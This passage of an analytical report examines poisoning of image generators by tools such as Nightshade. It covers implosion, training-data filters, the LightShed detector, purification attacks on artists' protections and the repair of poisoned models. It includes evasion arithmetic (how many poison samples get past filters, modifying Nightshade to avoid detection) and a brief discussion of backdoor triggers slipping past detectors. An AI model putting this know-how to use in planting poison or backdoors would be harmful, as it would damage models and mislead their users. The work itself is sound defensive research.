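Here $\epsilon(y)$ is the prediction with prompt $y$, $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ the prediction without one, and $s$ the guidance scale. Ding and colleagues used a scale of 7.5, which multiplies both the prompt's effect and any errors in it. Moderate damage to cross-attention might therefore produce very poor pictures. Regenerating the pictures at a lower scale would show how much of the implosion comes from guidance.

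Ding and colleagues suspect the retrained decoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its fragility may explain that model's blocks of color, but it can't be the only cause of implosion. The decoder runs only after the denoising network has finished, so it can't affect the attention maps, which are already noisy by then. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which doesn't have the retrained decoder, also imploded.

Experiments by Chen, Han and colleagues count against the simplest version of the idea that any update with so many wrong captions would ruin a model, whether or not an attacker had planned them. They trained more than 50 diffusion models with corrupted labels or captions. For the text-to-image models, they used the roughly 3 million image-caption pairs of Conceptual Captions and swapped the captions of randomly chosen pictures until 2.5% to 20% were wrong.

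With slight corruption, up to 7.5%, the models produced more varied pictures that had a better FID and matched the prompts more closely. A simplified mathematical analysis suggests that a little noise keeps a model from reproducing its training pictures too closely. At higher levels of corruption, almost every measure began to worsen, but some remained better than with clean data. Chen, Han and colleagues don't report a general breakdown even at 20%.

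Randomly swapped captions should raise AD about as much as mislabeled poison does, because the pictures match their captions equally badly. Yet a 20% poison share more than halved the utility of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out, while the poison samples for a concept all push the model in the same direction. Another is that Chen, Han and colleagues still had about 2.4 million correct pairs, compared with 40,000 in the poisoned update. AD is an average, so it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

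The fine-tuning itself may also have caused some of the harm. In the test with a single poisoned concept, images for unattacked words matched their prompts 83.2% of the time, down from 90% for the clean model. Alignment difficulty had hardly changed, and a 1% poison share aimed at one word is an unlikely cause of such a broad decline. Ding and colleagues specify a learning rate of 0.00004 for the poisoned models but don't make clear whether the clean one used the same rate. A higher rate would overwrite more of what the model had already learned, even without poison. A clean model trained with exactly the same settings would show whether fine-tuning contributed to the decline.

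### An experiment to separate them

Two more training runs would also help to separate these explanations. Each would update the model on 50,000 pairs, 4,000 of them mislabeled, but one run would target a single concept and the other would spread the mislabeled pairs across 500. Alignment difficulty (AD) would be about 0.470 in both. A third run, with 4,000 randomly swapped captions, would have about the same AD but no consistent false links. The table shows what each explanation predicts for words that nobody attacked.

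| Explanation | One concept compared with 500 | Another result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AD alone | About the same damage | Swapped captions do as much harm as poison |
| Tangled links between words and pictures | More damage with 500 | Clean cross-attention weights restore the model |
| Damaged shared features | Probably more damage with 500 | Pictures from an empty prompt also deteriorate |
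| Fragile decoder | No clear prediction | The same latents give better pictures with an older decoder |
| Noisy fine-tuning in general | About the same damage | Swapped captions do as much harm as poison |

The predictions in the first and last rows are the same because AD follows the amount of mislabeling so closely. If poisoning 500 concepts did more damage than poisoning one, that would support the idea that concepts are tangled, but count against AD as a measure of tangling. Existing runs with similar poison shares suggest that poisoning more concepts does more damage, but they used different models and datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the cause is tangled links or damaged features.

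## Filtering, cleaning and recovery, and poison in real use

Before training, a developer can screen the data for pairs that look wrong. Shan and colleagues tested several screening methods on Nightshade, using 300 poison samples per concept, as in their re-captioning test. That is 0.03% of the from-scratch model's data and about 0.3% of the SDXL update's. They assumed the trainer knows how the attacker makes the poison and has the same surrogate model.

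### Filtering the training pairs

An image-text matching filter scores how well each picture fits its caption and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. A loss filter runs each pair through a clean pretrained model and discards those with an unusually high training loss, because poison conflicts with what the model has learned. A gradient filter calculates how each pair would change the model's weights and flags those whose effect differs from that of most other data.

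The table shows how well these filters performed at settings that flagged 10% of clean pairs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the filter flagged. The gradient test used a dataset with 1% poison.

| Filter | Type of poison | Precision | Recall | Fall in attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching | Dirty-label | 91% | 89% | – |
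| Image-text matching | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | Less than 4 points |
| Training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | Less than 5 points |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | – | Under 32% | – |

The matching filter is a serious obstacle to dirty-label attacks. It would leave only about 33 of 300 mislabeled pictures, so an attacker who needed 500 in the training set would have to supply about 4,500. The filter missed more than half of Nightshade's correctly captioned pictures. To get 100 past it, an attacker would need about 190, and the extra 90 would take a little over two hours to compute at 94 seconds each. These estimates aren't in the paper.

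The precision figures are much higher than a trainer would see in practice, because precision depends on how common the poison is. Among 1 million clean pairs and 300 Nightshade samples, the matching filter would flag about 141 poison samples and 100,000 clean pairs. About one in 700 flagged pairs would be poison. That is too many pairs to check by hand, so the trainer would have to discard everything the filter flagged.

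Shan and colleagues point out that many clean pairs with a high loss are unusual pictures, which help a generator with less typical requests. Removing a tenth of the data with this filter may therefore do more harm than removing a tenth at random. If the filter removes more clean pictures of rare subjects than of common ones, it also leaves fewer clean examples of the rare subjects to offset any remaining poison.

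Combining filters would help only a little. If the matching and loss filters made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 72% of the Nightshade samples and discard 19% of the clean data. That would still leave about 84 of the 300 poison samples, and 50 were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80% on the from-scratch model.

Ding and colleagues found a worse trade-off for the clean-label poison in their implosion experiments. A CLIP-score cutoff that removed half the poison would also remove 21% of the clean pairs. In the run with 500 attacked concepts, about 10,000 poison samples and 23,700 clean pairs would remain, so the poison share would fall only from 40% to about 30%. That still exceeds the 20% share that reduced the model's utility from 88.4% to 55.2%.

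They also argue that loss filters can't work, but they base this on their graph model, not on measured losses. They assume that a sample's loss rises with its contribution to alignment difficulty, and find that the structural part of that contribution is nearly the same for clean and poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested a loss filter directly. It did clearly better than chance but left enough poison for the attack to work.

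### Watching for words that become more common

A trainer can also look for words that suddenly appear in more captions than before. To measure how much word counts vary by chance, Shan and colleagues compared two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples.

Adding 300 poison samples to the from-scratch model's data changed the frequency of more than 91% of the attacked concepts by less than 30%. An alarm set at a 30% change would miss most attacks and also go off for about a fifth of all concepts when there was no poisoning.

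Such an alarm would be even less useful in pre-training. By the 2% rule, poisoning "alien" in a dataset of 600 million pairs takes about 1,440 samples, which would add less than 3% to the 52,200 captions that already contain the word.

Checking for subjects that appear unusually often in captions might work better on a small update. "Dog" would normally appear in about 100 of 100,000 captions, and 300 poison samples would raise the count to 400. Chance alone would rarely change it by more than 20 or 30. However, the trainer would need to know what mix of subjects to expect, and that mix changes with the news, trends and the countries the data come from.

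### Learning a public tool's fingerprint

LightShed, the detection program by Foerster and colleagues, looks for the marks that particular protection tools leave, rather than for generally unusual pairs as the filters above do. Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, so a trainer can produce as many examples of their output as needed.

The trainer first runs a tool on a collection of clean pictures, which gives an altered copy of each. Subtracting the clean picture from its altered copy shows exactly what the tool changed.

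The trainer then uses these pairs to train an autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds the whole picture it receives, but this one learns to rebuild only the faint pattern that the tool added. If the drawing is clean, it should output almost nothing.

To decide whether a new picture is protected, LightShed measures how varied the values in that output are, using Shannon entropy:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

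Here $\hat\delta$ is the rebuilt alteration and $p_i$ is the fraction of it that has the value $i$. A blank output has an entropy of 0. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture. It can then subtract the alteration from the protected picture $x$ to produce a cleaned one:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need about 500,000 Nightshade pictures to get 100 past LightShed, compared with about 190 to get 100 past the image-text matching filter. A few false alarms would do little harm in a large dataset. If LightShed wrongly flagged one clean picture in 1,000, a trainer with 600 million pictures would lose only 600,000.

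Scanning that many pictures is probably practical too. Assuming one graphics card can check 50 pictures per second, 600 million would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, compared with the 150,000 it took to train the first Stable Diffusion.

A single LightShed model can recognize pictures from several tools, but it may not recognize pictures from every tool. If an attacker writes a private program, nobody can train LightShed on its pictures until someone identifies them. Attackers could also change Nightshade's public research code, for instance by using another encoder or a different limit on visible changes. LightShed therefore defends better against artists who use the standard app than against a skilled attacker who wants to stay hidden.

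### Why the alterations are easy to recognize

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, the December 2025 analysis, examined why LightShed works. The researchers took nine pictures in different styles and made three protected versions of each, using Glaze, Nightshade, and Nightshade followed by Glaze. They then ran all 36 pictures through LightShed and recorded how its internal layers responded.

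LightShed's internal codes grouped pictures mainly by subject, so a protected picture of a cow was still close to the original. But within each group, clean and Nightshade pictures formed separate clusters. The middle layers responded most strongly to the alterations, and a few channels in those layers produced much of the response.

The researchers also used a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves of different widths and directions. Glaze and Nightshade concentrated their changes along the directions already prominent in the picture, such as those of its main edges and shading, whereas random noise would spread its energy across all directions. This concentration probably helps hide the changes from people, but it also makes them predictable, so an autoencoder can learn what they look like.

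The researchers also tested LightShed on weakened alterations. They combined each of six kinds of noise with six masks at eight strengths and added the results to a clean picture, making 48 composites per kind. The table shows how many LightShed flagged.

| Noise added to the clean picture | Flagged by LightShed |
|---|---|
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 100% |
| From Nightshade | 93.8% |
| From Glaze | 50.0% |
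| Plain random noise | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0% |

The 93.8% detection rate for Nightshade is consistent with the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues report, because the masks hid or faded part of the alteration. Artists who follow the University of Chicago's advice to apply Nightshade and then Glaze may make their pictures easier to detect, since that combination had the highest detection rate.

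LightShed missed every composite with the coarsest random noise, which was unlike anything in its training data. It also flagged most composites with plain random noise, which isn't poison, so it might wrongly flag grainy photographs. Neither result shows that an attacker could avoid detection and still poison a model, because the researchers didn't train a generator on these composites.

### Cleaning pictures protected by Glaze and similar tools

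Removing an alteration is harder than detecting it, because the cleaned picture also has to look right. Most of the evidence on removal is about Glaze and other tools meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style, so it doesn't directly show how well the removal methods work on Nightshade.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool meant to prevent fake personalized pictures. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They then tried four ways of weakening the protection and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the resulting pictures.

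The most effective method was noisy upscaling. The forger adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures. The upscaler's developers trained it on pictures with this kind of noise, so it removes both the noise and much of the protective alteration.

Raters compared each imitation made from protected pictures with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected pictures. They would choose the imitation made from protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With noisy upscaling, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools. It was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones.

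Glaze also did worse than expected when the forger made no attempt to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time, but Hönig and colleagues calculated from Glaze's original evaluation that the rate should be 10% at most. They think the difference comes from the fine-tuning script they took from Hugging Face, and an artist cannot control which script a forger uses.

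The ratings came from paid online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice differences in style that other people miss. The protection also varied greatly between artists, and an artist has no simple way to predict how well it will work.

The Glaze team has answered several such attacks, including IMPRESS, an earlier cleaning method that searches for a version of the picture that the image encoder and decoder can rebuild accurately. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied that the method had little effect for artists whose styles the model had not already learned well. Noisy upscaling seems to avoid this weakness, since it worked about equally well for both groups of artists.

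The Glaze team acknowledged that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1.1 and changed the program in version 2.1 to resist it. In its response, the team describes protection as "an ongoing battle" in which artists update their tools and protect their pictures again. Hönig and colleagues object that new versions can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded or archived. *GLEAN* (2024) presents another learned cleaning method, trained on pictures protected with Glaze 2.1, and reports promising results.

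Cleaning no longer requires a specialized program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". In one test, they cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. They then used a CLIP classifier to list the three most likely styles for each picture the model generated.

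| Treatment before fine-tuning | Van Gogh among the top three styles | Van Gogh as the top style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| INSIGHT, a specialized cleaning method | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| FLUX, an ordinary image generator | 74.6% | 4.1% |

FLUX clearly weakened the protection, but Van Gogh was rarely the classifier's top prediction. The results don't include a model trained on unprotected paintings, so they don't show how much of the style the cleaning restored.

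A second test raises doubts about LightShed's ability to clean pictures. Pleimling and colleagues protected 100 pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them in various ways and used small groups of them to teach a generator a new word for "cat". In over 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the results from unprotected pictures to those from pictures cleaned by LightShed. They concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist, even though the version they used was trained for Mist.

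Another possible explanation is that Mist did little harm in this test and LightShed's cleaning itself damaged the pictures. The raters showed no statistically significant preference for results from clean pictures over results from pictures that still had Mist's protection. The study was small, with 15 participants in this part, and one of its researchers had helped to develop LightShed.

Raters liked the results from GPT-4o's cleaned pictures best, in many cases better than those from the originals. However, a powerful generator can redraw a picture instead of just cleaning it. That may be fine for someone who only needs more pictures of cats, but a forger who wants an artist's exact brushwork could lose some of it.

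### When a discarded picture still helps the artist

A company training on hundreds of millions of pictures has little reason to clean protected ones, because detecting and discarding them takes less work and other pictures are easy to find. Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would still be useful in that case, because it would act as a "do-not-train" filter. Artists who wanted their work kept out of training would get that result even though the poison never reached the model.

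The usual alternatives to Nightshade depend on the cooperation of the company training the model. An artist can join an opt-out list or add an instruction to a website's robots.txt file, which asks automated programs not to copy certain pages. A company can ignore both, and outsiders have no reliable way to find out whether it did. Nightshade gives the company a reason to leave the artist's pictures out, because training on enough altered pictures can damage its model.

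However, reliable detection makes Nightshade less of a deterrent. Its developers hoped the risk of poisoning would make unlicensed scraping more expensive and encourage companies to pay for pictures. If a company can remove nearly all the poisoned pictures with one inexpensive scan, it can keep scraping everything else without permission. Work by artists who use Nightshade would be left out of the training data, but other artists would be no better off.

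The argument is also stronger for large general datasets than for imitation of a particular artist. Someone who wants to copy one illustrator can't replace that illustrator's pictures with someone else's, so they have a strong reason to clean them. Even someone training a general model may pick up the artist's work if a client, gallery or fan has posted an unprotected copy.

### Testing the finished model

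A trainer who misses the poison could still detect most attacks on single words, and any general decline, by testing every new version of the model on the same long list of ordinary prompts. The 22,833 words that Shan and colleagues found in LAION-Aesthetic's captions would be a reasonable list. At two seconds per picture, generating ten pictures for each word would take about 127 hours on one graphics card, a small fraction of the computing time needed for training.

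Such a test wouldn't find a backdoor unless the list included the trigger. Backdoor detectors instead inspect prompts, weights or training data for signs of tampering. In the 2026 tests described earlier, prompt inspectors missed most semantic triggers. PEFTGuard caught every poisoned LoRA file in its better settings but also flagged many clean ones.

A prompt inspector can easily miss a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing". A weight inspector works without the trigger, but it must be trained on examples of poisoned files, much as LightShed must be trained on examples of protected pictures. Both detectors were tested on backdoors planted by attackers who controlled the training or edited the weights, so the results don't show how well they would find a backdoor planted through scraped pictures.

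### Repairing an imploded model

If a model has imploded, its developer can try to repair it by training it further on clean data. Ding and colleagues tested this on the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had fine-tuned on 30,000 clean pairs and 20,000 clean-label poison samples for 500 concepts. The table shows how often its pictures matched their prompts after further training on clean pairs only.

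| Clean pairs in the repair | All concepts | Unattacked concepts | Attacked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 65.2% | 66.8% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Model before the attack | 90% | 90% | – |

The first 10,000 pairs recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy, but the next 20,000 raised the total only to 50%. At that slower pace, full recovery would take more than 100,000 further pairs. Attacked and unattacked concepts recovered at about the same rate, which fits the earlier finding that implosion damages the model's response to words in general.

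Part of the remaining gap may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the poison. When Ding and colleagues poisoned only one concept, the score for unattacked words still fell to 83.2%. If a model trained with these settings can reach only about 83%, the repair recovered nearly two-thirds of what was possible. Repairing the model at a lower learning rate would help test this. The table also leaves out how good the repaired model's pictures looked.

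Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the last clean version of the model is probably more efficient. This restores the model at once and requires only storing old versions. Shan and colleagues consider it impractical at this scale to remove only the poison's effects using current methods for making models forget particular data.

To go back to an earlier version of the model, the developer has to identify the last clean version, but a poisoned word that few people use might go unnoticed through several updates. The developer also has to find and remove the poison before repeating the update. If the poison entered during pre-training, there may be no clean version to go back to.

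### How many people use these tools

Artists took up Nightshade quickly. Its developers counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days, and several companies in creative industries then asked about using it on their own copyrighted work. By mid-2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to LightShed's project page, while a University of Cambridge statement puts the total at almost nine million.

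These figures don't measure how much poison is online. They count the two tools together, and Glaze isn't designed to damage general models. One person may also download several versions, and some people may install a program but never publish a picture altered with it.

As a rough example, if one download in 100 led to ten published Nightshade pictures, there would be 880,000 of them, or about 0.15% of a dataset of 600 million if a scraper found them all. But they would cover many subjects, and users who altered the same subject might have chosen different destination concepts. By the 2% rule, which is very uncertain at this scale, poisoning "portrait" alone would take nearly 400,000 pictures that all shared one destination.

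A small, coordinated group could do more with a rarer word. The estimate for "alien" was 1,440 pictures, so about 150 artists could supply enough by publishing ten each. They would all have to use the same destination, and their pictures would have to get past the scraper's selection and any detector. A company that scanned its data with a detector like LightShed would probably remove almost all of the poisoned pictures.

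### Has poison damaged a commercial generator?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned pictures damaging a commercial image generator. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, so these companies have had time to prepare. OpenAI has since blocked some requests for pictures in the style of living artists, but that doesn't affect which pictures enter the training data.

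If a new model produced noise for ordinary prompts, its developer would almost certainly notice during testing and wouldn't release it. The public might see only a delay, or nothing at all, because companies have little reason to announce a failed training run.

Damage to a single word would be much harder for outsiders to recognize. Even clean generators sometimes fail to draw what a prompt describes, and a poor picture of a rare animal could result from too few examples in the training data. Commercial services may also rewrite prompts or switch models without telling users. Without access to the training data, an outsider can't connect a strange picture to a particular set of poison samples.

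The artists can't easily tell either, because they don't know which of their pictures a company collected, whether it replaced the captions, or whether a filter removed the pictures before training. If a model still draws dogs well, the poison may have failed, or it may never have reached the training run.

A public experiment could provide better evidence. A group could choose a rare object and an unrelated subject for generators to draw in its place, record both choices in a sealed statement, and publish several thousand altered pictures over a year. It would then prompt each new version of the major generators for that object and for a similar one that nobody had attacked. If only the attacked object began to resemble the chosen subject, and only in versions trained after the pictures appeared, poisoning would be the most likely cause. If nothing changed, the group still wouldn't know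 which defenses, if any, had stopped the poison.
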